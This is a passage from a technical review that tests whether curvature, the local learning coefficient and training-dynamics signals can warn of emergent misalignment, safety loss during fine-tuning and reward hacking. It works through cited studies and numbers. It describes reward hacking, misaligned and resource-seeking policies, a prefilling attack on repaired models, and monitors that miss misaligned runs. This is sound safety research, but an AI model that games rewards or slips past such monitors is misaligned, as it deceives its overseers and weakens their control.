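Small gradients also cause numerical errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that grokking tasks produce extremely low losses and large logits, which together lead to floating-point errors. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard software rounds the gradient of the correct answer's logit to zero once that logit is much larger than the others. Correcting this made networks with weight decay grok sooner, so rounding can change when grokking happens as well as the signal.

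The defect is especially sensitive to rounding error because calculating it involves subtracting two almost identical parameter vectors. In a network with 290,000 weights near 0.05, 32-bit rounding would contribute roughly 10⁻⁶ to the length of the difference. With gradients of length 0.1 and Xu's step size of 10⁻³, the calculation then divides by 10⁻⁸, so rounding alone could produce a defect of about 100. Xu enlarges the scale of the measurement when gradients are too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which should help. Repeating a few readings in 64-bit arithmetic would show how much error remains.

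### What the interventions test

Xu also tried to change when grokking happened by altering the updates. On Dyck, one large push along the commutator direction brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, the same kind of push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeatedly adding small amounts of noise seemed to bring it forward. In modular arithmetic, pushes of up to 500 times the normal step had no effect in any of 27 runs.

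The reported 32% SCAN speed-up is uncertain. The noisy run grokked at about step 8,500, only 11% sooner than the fastest baseline run, which grokked at step 9,500. It also grokked later than the three ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate in the main experiment, which grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

Other interventions restricted training to the few directions that had dominated an earlier run. In modular arithmetic, removing three quarters of the gradient outside 16 such directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing all of the gradient outside the 16 dominant directions stopped grokking, but so did confining the network to 16 random directions. Xu takes this as evidence that movement outside the dominant directions is necessary. It is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show that a rising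 defect is necessary, because the experiment removes part of the gradient rather than the defect. Even a proven cause might not make a good alarm, since it could also be present in runs where something else prevents the jump.

### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Neural network losses have many flat directions, and the Hessian describes such losses incompletely. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) gives two simple sources of these directions. Multiplying the input to a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number does not change the network's output. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two multiplied matrices, such as those in a LoRA adapter, does not change their product.

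Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes such losses by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) expresses the LLC in bits, as the extra information needed to find parameters with half the excess loss.

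| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 100x² + y² | 200 and 2 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | 0.75 |
| x², with y unused | 2 and 0 | 0.5 |

The first two losses have very different sharpness but the same LLC. The last two have the same Hessian but different LLCs, because the y⁴ term eventually raises the loss, while changing an unused parameter leaves it flat. If the loss curves upward in every direction, as in the first two rows, the LLC is half the number of parameters, and flat directions reduce it.

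Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that the LLC also stays the same under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. In the one-number adapter with loss (ba − 1)²/2, the sharpness was 2 or about 100 depending on how the product was split between b and a, but the LLC is 0.5 in both cases.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at the trained parameters w* and takes gradient steps with added random noise, while a spring-like term pulls the parameters back towards w*. The estimate is

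nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. In a quadratic bowl, each direction adds an average of 1/(2nβ) to the loss, so it contributes one half to the estimate. A flat direction adds nothing.

LLC estimates can be biased even where the true value is known. For the product of a 100 by r matrix and an r by 100 matrix, the LLC should be 100r − 0.5r². Lakkapragada's measurements fitted a curve of the right shape, but both coefficients were about 13% to 14% too small. The bias would matter little if it stayed constant during a run, but nobody can assume it does when the loss landscape is changing.

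### Two directions for the same measure

Cullen and colleagues used the LLC to study grokking in two-layer networks with squared activations. It falls as the network moves from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one, and the estimated curve follows the onset of generalization. Singular learning theory explains why the second solution should win. With n training examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

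n × loss + λ log n.

Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the one with the lower LLC has the advantage, but we can't tell from this when training will find it. Lakkapragada trained 500 modular-addition networks, of which 168 grokked, and found only a weak relation between the change in LLC and the time to grok.

In reinforcement learning, the LLC can move in the opposite direction. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory by replacing the loss with regret, the best achievable expected reward minus the current policy's expected reward. They tested it with a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse earned more reward, up to 1, for finding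 the cheese sooner.

The mouse learned in stages, and Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at several checkpoints within each stage in 25 runs.

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply between stages while the LLC rose. The size of the weights grew steadily, so the LLC was not just measuring weight size. The LLC was also not just a rescaled version of regret, because the ratio of the change in LLC to the change in regret differed between transitions.

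The stage 3 estimate may partly measure how easily noise breaks a precise policy. The sampler used nβ = 1,000, so an LLC of 329 means that the sampled policies had an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained policy's. That is a third of the maximum reward, and unlike cross-entropy loss, regret has an upper limit. The ordering of the stages is more convincing than the exact values.

### Does the LLC rise before the policy changes?

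Elliott and colleagues observed that the LLC rises during a transition, as their theory predicts. They report no lead time, so the result is not evidence of early warning.

In a more promising further experiment, they estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of stages 2 and 3 both have zero regret. The LLC often still jumped or changed slope when the mouse moved from stage 2 to stage 3. So estimates from episodes where performance had not changed could still reveal a change in behaviour in other episodes, as a monitor for emergent misalignment must do. But these estimates varied much more within and between runs, and the signal still came with the transition rather than before it.

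Training settings gave the better forecast here too. Elliott and colleagues used the share of random cheese positions and the rate at which reward declined with time to predict when the mouse would leave stage 1. Their linear formula, which did not use the LLC, had an R² of 0.993 and a worst error of about 9%.

### Simpler policies can be less aligned

If training in the main gridworld example stops during stage 2, the mouse goes to the corner when the designer wanted it to find the cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that such a policy can persist for more than lack of training time. In the Bayesian theory, a simple policy beats a better but more complex one as long as

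extra LLC of the complex policy > (n / log n) × extra regret of the simple policy,

where n is the number of episodes. With the LLCs of the first two stages, the difference is 98. If the regret gap were 0.1, the theory would favour the simple policy until about 8,900 episodes. With a gap of 0.01, it would do so until about 114,000. A failure that rarely costs any reward could therefore last a long time.

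They suggest that the same preference for simplicity contributes to reward hacking. A reward model might learn to score longer responses higher because length is a simpler pattern than quality, and training a policy on those scores would then amplify the mistake. They also suggest that acquiring resources may be simpler to represent than many strategies tailored to different tasks.

The argument assumes that ordinary training behaves like Bayesian learning, which Elliott and colleagues describe as an open problem. It also doesn't imply that misaligned policies always have a lower LLC, since exploiting a test harness might require a more complex policy than solving the task. A low or steady LLC is therefore not evidence of safety. A large rise doesn't always indicate misalignment either, since the LLC rose substantially from stage 2 to stage 3, when the mouse began doing what its designer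 wanted.

### From small networks to a pretrained model

The tests in this section also apply to language models. A curvature alarm should perform better than one that always goes off at the same training step. Its reported performance should include runs where it didn't go off and runs where misaligned behaviour never appeared. Including these runs matters even more when misalignment is rare.

The lead times themselves do not carry over to fine-tuning. Xu's networks started from random weights and trained on the same small dataset many times, with the strong weight decay needed for grokking. Like the networks in saddle-to-saddle theory, they are poor stand-ins for a language model that already generalizes before fine-tuning begins. Many fine-tuning runs pass through their data only once, so they may have no long period between memorizing and generalizing in which a warning could come. Xu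 has not tested the defect in models with billions of parameters.

The alarm rule also needs changing for a short run. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was last safe at step 8. A monitor that took readings every four steps from the start would use steps 0, 4 and 8 for its baseline, so the first reading that could raise an alarm would come at step 12, when misalignment was already measurable. Taking five defect measurements at every reading would also use five times as many gradient passes as the training.

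The LLC is even harder to use. Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains of 6,000 steps at each checkpoint, a total of 30,000 gradient steps, with new episodes at every step. Lakkapragada used 500 steps for modular addition, but even this is more than ten times the length of the insecure-code run. The LLC is also defined at a local minimum, which a model partway through fine-tuning has usually not reached. The sampler may then continue the training instead of exploring around w*. If nβ is 1,000 and the samples have an average loss 0.05 below the checkpoint's, the estimate is −50, although a true LLC cannot be negative. A developer who sees such a value should discard it rather than interpret it as a sudden simplification of the model.

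## Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when every training example is harmless. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, and several later studies have measured related kinds of curvature in language models. Most of these studies compare models only before and after fine-tuning, so they can show that curvature and behaviour are connected, but not how much warning a monitor would give.

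### How curvature could bend training towards unsafe behaviour

Springer and colleagues measure the decline in a safe behaviour as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal responses to safety prompts. They assume that the starting model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of responses, so this fall equals the KL divergence from the starting model. For a small parameter change Δ, the divergence is about ½Δ'FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix on the safety prompts. Without the assumption, a small first step could raise or lower safety in proportion to its length.

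If fine-tuning moved the parameters in a random direction, it would do almost no damage. A random step of length d in n dimensions costs d² × trace(F)/(2n) on average. With 3 billion parameters and a trace of 1,000, a step of length 1 would cost about 0.0000002. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning is more dangerous under three conditions:

1. Almost all of F's curvature lies in a few sensitive directions.
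2. The first fine-tuning gradient g is nearly perpendicular to those directions.
3. The vector Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, has a component along them.

Under gradient flow, meaning infinitesimally small steps, the initial velocity −g and acceleration Hg move the parameters in a short time t by

Δ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³.

Only the second term matters along the sensitive directions, so the drift there grows as t². Let γ be the size of Hg along those directions, with each component multiplied by the square root of its Fisher eigenvalue. Substituting the drift into ½Δ'FΔ gives a safety loss of about γ²t⁴/8.

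For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy, the safety loss is 50y², and training starts at x = y = 0. The first gradient is (−1, 0), which has no component along the sensitive direction y, but the Hessian times the gradient, Hg, is (0, 0.2), which lies along y. After time t, training has moved x by about t and y by about 0.1t². The safety loss is then about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.002 at t = 0.25 and 0.5 at t = 1.

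A small initial slope along y changes how early damage grows. If the fine-tuning loss also contains −0.1y, y grows as 0.1t + 0.1t². The slope contributes more than the curvature until t = 1, so early damage grows as t². Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate case that needs no second-order theory.

### A gap in the fourth-power law

The step from drift to damage needs a further assumption. The approximation ½Δ'FΔ has an error of order Δ³, and Δ grows in proportion to t, so the proof subtracts an error of order t³ from a term of order t⁴. When t is small, the error can exceed that term.

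Changing the safety loss in the example to 50(y − 0.1x²)² shows why this matters. The Fisher matrix at the starting point stays the same, so the three conditions still hold with the same γ. But the safe region is now a curved valley that training happens to follow, so the safety loss at t = 1 is about 0.00005 instead of 0.5.

Springer and colleagues rule this case out in an appendix by requiring γ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the sensitive directions rotate as the parameters move. The main theorem omits this requirement, so the claim that damage is "structurally inevitable" under the three listed conditions is too strong. Curvature can push a model out of its safe region, but whether it does also depends on the region's shape.

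Springer and colleagues suggest estimating γ before training and tracking the drift during it, though they tested neither. They consider the second-order calculation too computationally demanding, but a single Hessian-vector product gives Hg. The monitor could then estimate γ² by taking the dot product of Hg with each safety example's gradient and averaging the squares.

Tracking the drift could give useful early warning if the fourth-power law held. Suppose safety fails when the drift reaches a critical size at time T. The drift would reach a tenth of that size at 0.32T, when the safety loss is 1% of its value at T. But this method would detect movement along directions chosen before the run, not a change in curvature, and the developer would need earlier runs to find the critical size.

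### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more damage when the weight change lies along sensitive directions. They estimated a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after randomly projecting the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the theory requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration results from the small sample.

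For each fine-tuned model, they projected the weight change in the same way and calculated Δ'FΔ, which they call the overlap score. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A judge model then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored 1.24 and LLaMA scored 1.11.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
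|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

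Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the first three datasets scored much lower. One exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected, by matching gradients, as likely to damage safety. Training on it damaged safety in both fully fine-tuned models, but its overlap score did not stand out clearly from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the instructions could explain this.

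GSM8K belongs to the low-overlap group, yet full fine-tuning on it left Qwen3 with a harmfulness score of 3.42, not far below the 3.68 for Alpaca Top 100. The overlap score may therefore identify the type of dataset better than it predicts harm.

The score also grows with the squared length of the weight change. Data to which the model assigns low probability will usually produce a larger change, and therefore more overlap, whatever the direction of the change. Dividing the score by the squared length would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

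The overlap score showed no clear relation to harmfulness in models fine-tuned with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions in the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. This seriously limits the score's use as a monitor because many developers fine-tune with adapters, and most of the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier used them too.

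Even where the overlap score works, its published version gives no early warning, because it can only be computed from the finished weight change. By then, the developer could test the finished model instead. Computing the score at every checkpoint would be easy, but Springer and colleagues do not report doing this, so they do not show how early it could warn. Their test also measures compliance with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment usually means harmful answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* found no strong signal of emergent misalignment on a standard test of harmful compliance, so results for one behaviour may not carry over to the other.

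### The broadly misaligned solution may be flatter

The best evidence about curvature in emergent misalignment comes from Soligo and colleagues, and it suggests that rising sharpness could be the wrong warning sign. The broadly misaligned solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one, was more stable under noise, and needed a smaller change to the parameters.

The broadly misaligned model's lower loss is surprising, since the narrow model learned exactly what the data showed. One possible explanation is that a narrow model has to distinguish questions on the harmful subject from other questions. Suppose it gives the harmful answer a probability of 95% on most medical questions but only 5% on the one in twenty that it misclassifies as non-medical. Its average loss is 0.20. A broadly misaligned model that gives every harmful answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, although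 its average probability is slightly lower. The narrow model's loss is higher because cross-entropy heavily penalises the few harmful answers to which it gives a low probability.

Greater stability under noise suggests lower average curvature, but not necessarily lower sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Near a minimum, small random noise raises the loss in proportion to the average eigenvalue. A solution with eigenvalues 10, 0, 0 and 0 has an average of 2.5, so its loss rises less than that of a solution with four eigenvalues of 4, even though its sharpness is higher. If the noise is proportional to the size of the fine-tuning change, a smaller change also means less noise. Halving the change would halve the noise and cut the rise in loss by three quarters at the same curvature.

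Still, a developer can't assume that a run becomes sharper as it becomes broadly misaligned. If the broadly misaligned solution is flatter than the narrow one, an alarm triggered by rising sharpness might flag the narrow run and miss the broad one. An alarm for falling sharpness isn't an obvious replacement, because the cross-entropy loss often flattens as a model fits its data.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad solution changed the model's predictions on text from the pre-training distribution more than the narrow solution did. This is a reason to measure the curvature of the KL divergence on general text, which could be high in the direction of the broad solution even where the fine-tuning loss is flat.

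They report that different emergently misaligned models converge on the same direction in their internal activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that this agreement depends on the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned. A monitor that uses a direction learned from one dataset could therefore give misleading results on another.

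### The refusal loss can become sharper

Curvature can rise when it is measured on a safety loss. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless instructions. After this fine-tuning, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 10,000 safety examples went from answering none of the harmful requests in a benchmark to answering 59.6% of them. A version trained on 256 safety examples reached 85.7%.

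Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher in each layer, with refusals as the target responses. Safety training had lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, it continued to fall in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in one of the last layer's weight matrices. In a control that measured science knowledge instead of refusals, it rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the same matrix.

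The rise may partly reflect the drop in refusals. The empirical Fisher averages squared gradients. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. A fall in p from 99% to 96.7% multiplies the squared gradient by about 11. This effect would not explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the sharpening is more informative than its size.

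Guo and colleagues tested whether the last layer controls refusal by copying its activations from the safe model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. But the model computes its next-token scores directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage began. This is therefore weak evidence that sharpening in the last layer caused the failure.

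LoRA and ASAM, an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, both reduced the damage. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, the share of harmful requests answered was:

| Fine-tuning method | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Guo and colleagues attribute this protection to less sharpening near the output. But the methods also differed in batch size, and LoRA changed the learning rate and the set of trainable parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness.

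Another of their experiments gives some indirect support to the theory of Springer and colleagues. They selected harmless examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples. After fine-tuning on these, the model with 256 safety examples still answered 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. The selection therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. However, a gradient that has low similarity to a harmful gradient is not necessarily perpendicular to every sensitive direction, so ordinary first-order damage could also explain the result.

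The Fisher measurements were taken only before and after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the last layer sharpened before the model stopped refusing, at the same time or afterwards.

### Curvature and the loss of earlier training

Some curvature measurements indicate how easily further training will erase a behaviour, desirable or not. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on mixtures of fine-tuning and pre-training data in different proportions. It then trained the model on pre-training data alone and measured how each step changed the fine-tuning loss.

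The curvature term in that change, ½Δ'HΔ for a step Δ, became more important as the share of fine-tuning data increased. The curvature grew along the direction in which the pre-training data moved the model. A step perpendicular to the fine-tuning gradient can therefore still erase what the model learned. If such a step has length 0.01 and the curvature along it is 1,000, the loss rises by 0.05.

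This supports part of the argument by Springer and colleagues, because curvature can cause forgetting when the two gradients don't conflict. But it also makes sharpness harder to use as a safety signal. Sharpness along this direction could mean that further training will easily remove a harmful behaviour or, after safety training, that the safe behaviour is fragile.

The finding is compatible with the stability that Soligo and colleagues observed. They tested resistance to noise, while the Pythia experiment measured curvature along the path of a particular kind of training, and a solution can be flat in most directions but very steep along that path.

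Predictions from local curvature also become less accurate as fine-tuning moves the weights further from their starting point. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on code and compared the resulting pre-training loss with a quadratic prediction from the starting Hessian. The prediction usually overestimated the loss. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew at higher ones, and accuracy was lower for models with longer pre-training. A monitor using this formula would therefore tend to overstate the danger, most of all in the runs that change the model most. The calculation also used the actual fine-tuning update, so it could not have been done before the run.

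### Behaviour can change while the landscape looks the same

A curvature monitor could also miss a loss of safety if the part of the loss landscape it measures keeps its shape. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss surfaces of Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on general instructions. The paper evaluated the loss on a 20 by 20 grid around each model, along two directions built from gradients. By the paper's measure, the curvature pattern changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general text.

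However, in their safety tests, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of data raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%. The two results come from slightly different models, but they suggest that safety can deteriorate without much visible change in this slice of the landscape.

The measure of change also doesn't depend on scale. It is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two curvature patterns, so if curvature became ten times as large everywhere on the grid, the measured change would be zero. The near-identical surfaces are therefore consistent with the elevenfold sharpening that Guo and colleagues found, and they don't show that the sharpness for harmful content stayed the same.

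Bach and colleagues use curvature to repair the model after the damage has occurred. Their update raises the loss on harmful responses while limiting damage to the task the model has learned. To compute it, they multiply the gradient of the loss on harmful responses by an approximate inverse of the task loss's Hessian. If that gradient is (1, 1) and the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 in those two directions, the update is proportional to (0.01, 1), so the model moves mostly in the second direction, which affects the task loss less.

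| Model | Harmful responses after LoRA | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The repaired models had a slightly higher loss on the fine-tuning task. The repair was also less effective when an attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer. Under this attack, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

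A repair like this needs curvature at only one point, after someone has found the problem, so it can work even if curvature never gives early warning. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to stop their models answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, so a developer may not need second-order methods for the repair either.

### Staying close to the starting model is not enough

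Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that limiting how far fine-tuning moves the parameters doesn't prevent changes on other tasks, which they call spillover. For example, if a model's output is the dot product of its parameters and the input, the smallest parameter change that raises its output by 1 on the input (1, 0) is also (1, 0). This change raises the output on the input (8, 6) by 8. A penalty that halves the parameter change reduces the spillover to 4, but it also halves the intended change.

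Their theorem extends this idea to nonlinear models fine-tuned on a few examples with squared error. It gives a lower bound on the average squared change in other outputs, proportional to the squared size of the intended change. The proportion depends on how much the directions in which the training examples push the parameters overlap with the directions that affect other outputs. Up to a constant factor, this overlap is the smallest Gauss-Newton curvature of a loss on the other task along any direction that the training examples span.

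The theorem assumes that the model stays almost linear in its parameters during fine-tuning. The bound also weakens as the number of training examples grows, because it uses the smallest curvature, and it may be uninformative for a dataset with thousands of examples. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on linear regression and small neural networks, including one with a single attention layer, but not on language models. In the attention model, penalising distance from the starting parameters greatly reduced the total movement, but substantial spillover remained when the overlap was large.

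Spillover here means any change in outputs, good or bad. The result still shows that the distance a model has moved is a poor measure of safety. The KL term of Soligo and colleagues is more direct because it penalises changes in the outputs on other subjects.

Awasthi and colleagues also found that outputs could change more for inputs further from the training data than for nearby ones. For language models, distance in the model's internal representation seems more informative. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the centre drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

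That correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result for each model, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. But the measurement needs no Hessian and is available before the first training step. It predicts which prompts misalignment will affect but not when the misalignment will appear.

### Transition signals that did not hold up

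*An Emergent Mirage*, the most direct test of whether training signals accompany emergent misalignment, gave a mostly negative result. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then the risky advice again. It tracked the gradient norm and the movement of the adapter weights, and tested behaviour every 25 steps.

Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition in the adapter as a model became misaligned. To look for this transition, *An Emergent Mirage* took the vectors from the adapter's position at each step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, and computed their cosine similarity. The similarity is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction.

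In a rank-1 adapter, this similarity jumped at about step 200 of the first risky phase. It did not jump this way again in the later phases, including the second risky one, but rose and fell repeatedly whether the data were making the model more or less aligned. An alarm based on the first jump would have missed the second risky phase, and one based on the later peaks would also have gone off during safe training.

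The paper also reports that the first jump didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, but the behavioural results it cites for this are from a rank-32 adapter. The failure to recur is therefore stronger evidence than the mismatch in timing.

In the rank-32 run, the gradient norm instead jumped when the data changed, at about steps 700 and 1,400, and was generally lower on safe advice than on risky advice. The only spike within a phase was near step 200, and the paper describes it as spurious. Developers learn nothing new from the jumps at dataset changes, because they already know when the data change.

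The smaller gradients on safe advice may have causes other than the resistance to misalignment that the paper tentatively suggests. An aligned model already gives safe answers a fairly high probability, so it has less to learn from them. The original safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise in a gradient, which could make the gradient smaller even if both kinds of answer were equally easy to learn.

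Response length confounded the behavioural tests. At first, just 40 safe examples appeared to realign the model, and later attempts to misalign it again failed. Once the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, the model could be misaligned again. A benign control run for a curvature monitor therefore needs answers of the same length as the harmful ones, because a difference in length could itself change the gradient or the Hessian.

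## Evidence from reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Several studies have reduced reward hacking by steering training towards flat regions of the reward landscape. They give good experimental evidence that flattening delays hacking, and some evidence that hacked policies sit at sharp optima. This evidence doesn't establish that sharpness rises before hacking begins, and none of the studies reports a lead time.

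### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues assume that two responses with nearly the same meaning should receive nearly the same reward. Suppose a judge model gives a wrong answer 1 point, but gives the same answer 5 points with extra brackets around it. At least one of these scores must be wrong. A policy that has learned to add the brackets is on a narrow peak in the reward, because a small change to its responses would lose most of the reward.

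They measure the accuracy of a proxy reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. This treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that a rater prefers the first response, then penalises wrong predictions. Ideally, training would minimize this loss on pairs of responses from the current policy, but that would require new ratings throughout the run. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared length of the policy gradient instead, and justify this in three steps:

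1. Penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where a small change in the parameters costs little expected reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. Each such pair adds to the Bradley–Terry loss, so having fewer of them removes one source of error.

The step from parameters to responses treats a response as a point in continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian distribution around a mean. Suppose that moving the mean by up to D costs at most C in expected reward, and that the slope of the reward changes at a rate of at most β. The slope at the mean is then at most

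G = C/D + βD/2 + βz,

where z is the average distance of a response from the mean. Two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in reward by more than K only if at least one of them is further than (K/δ − G)/β from the mean.

For example, for one-dimensional responses with C = 0.1, D = 0.2, β = 2, z = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and K = 2, the policy would produce such pairs at most 13% of the time. At a sharper maximum with C = 0.4, the limit exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

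The link to accuracy assumes that the true reward also changes gradually. If the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5, raters prefer the better one at most 62% of the time. If the proxy rewards differ by 2, the predicted rate is at least 88%. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the excess Bradley–Terry loss is at least twice the square of the gap between the predicted and actual rates, multiplied by the share of pairs with such a gap. If 10% of pairs have this gap, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

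This result gives only a lower limit on the error. If the policy never produces such a pair, the limit is zero, but the proxy reward can still be badly wrong. For example, a reward model that gives every long answer the same high score would be flat among long answers.

The proof also gives only an upper limit on the distance D, based on the direction in which parameter changes move the response most, but bounding G requires a lower limit. If a parameter change of length 1 can move the response by 10 in one direction but only 0.1 in another, flatness in the parameters guarantees robustness only up to 0.1.

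Language models fit these assumptions poorly, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Text is discrete, and the distance between two responses is hard to define. In mathematics, the true reward can also change abruptly, because changing one digit turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A large difference in proxy reward between two similar solutions may therefore be correct.

### Whether hacked policies are sharp

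The most detailed measurements come from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained the language model Pythia 1B on a summarization task against a proxy reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. They tracked the gradient norm (the length of the gradient), the proxy reward model's Bradley–Terry loss and a measure of sharpness. All three fell once the proxy reward had levelled off, so the proxy was more accurate where the landscape was flatter. They show this with curves from one run and do not give a correlation coefficient.

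They define sharpness as the largest drop in expected reward among 32 random changes to the parameters, not as a Hessian eigenvalue. A random change can lower the reward because of the slope alone, even without curvature. If the reward were exactly linear in the parameters, the largest of the 32 drops would be about two standard deviations, and the standard deviation is proportional to the gradient norm. Some of the agreement between sharpness and gradient norm may therefore come from this definition.

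Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, report a negative correlation between sharpness and preference quality during the training of an image generator. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model and used two others to stand in for human preference. They measured sharpness as the drop in reward when an image was changed slightly in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. The correlation was −0.80 for one stand-in and −0.67 for the other.

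Small distances between outputs are more meaningful for images than for text, because images are continuous. But a small step downhill mainly measures the slope of the reward with respect to the image, not the curvature of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Quantities that both drift during a run also often correlate strongly, as with signal A in the invented example at the start. Kim and Sim do not report which changed first.

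Sharp solutions also appear without reward hacking. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on problems, with rewards based on a check of the final answer. Random noise in the weights raised the training loss by 0.443 after ordinary GRPO and by 0.060 after a version that favours flat regions. Yet the sharper model solved slightly more problems on the first attempt, 15.6% compared with 15.2%. The flatter model's advantage was variety, since it solved 67.3% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.8% for the sharper model.

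Preference training can also leave large positive and negative eigenvalues. *Learning Where It Matters* reports eigenvalues ranging from about −143 to about 150 in the final layer of a model trained with DPO. Using either extreme as a sign of misalignment would require a baseline from a comparable well-behaved model.

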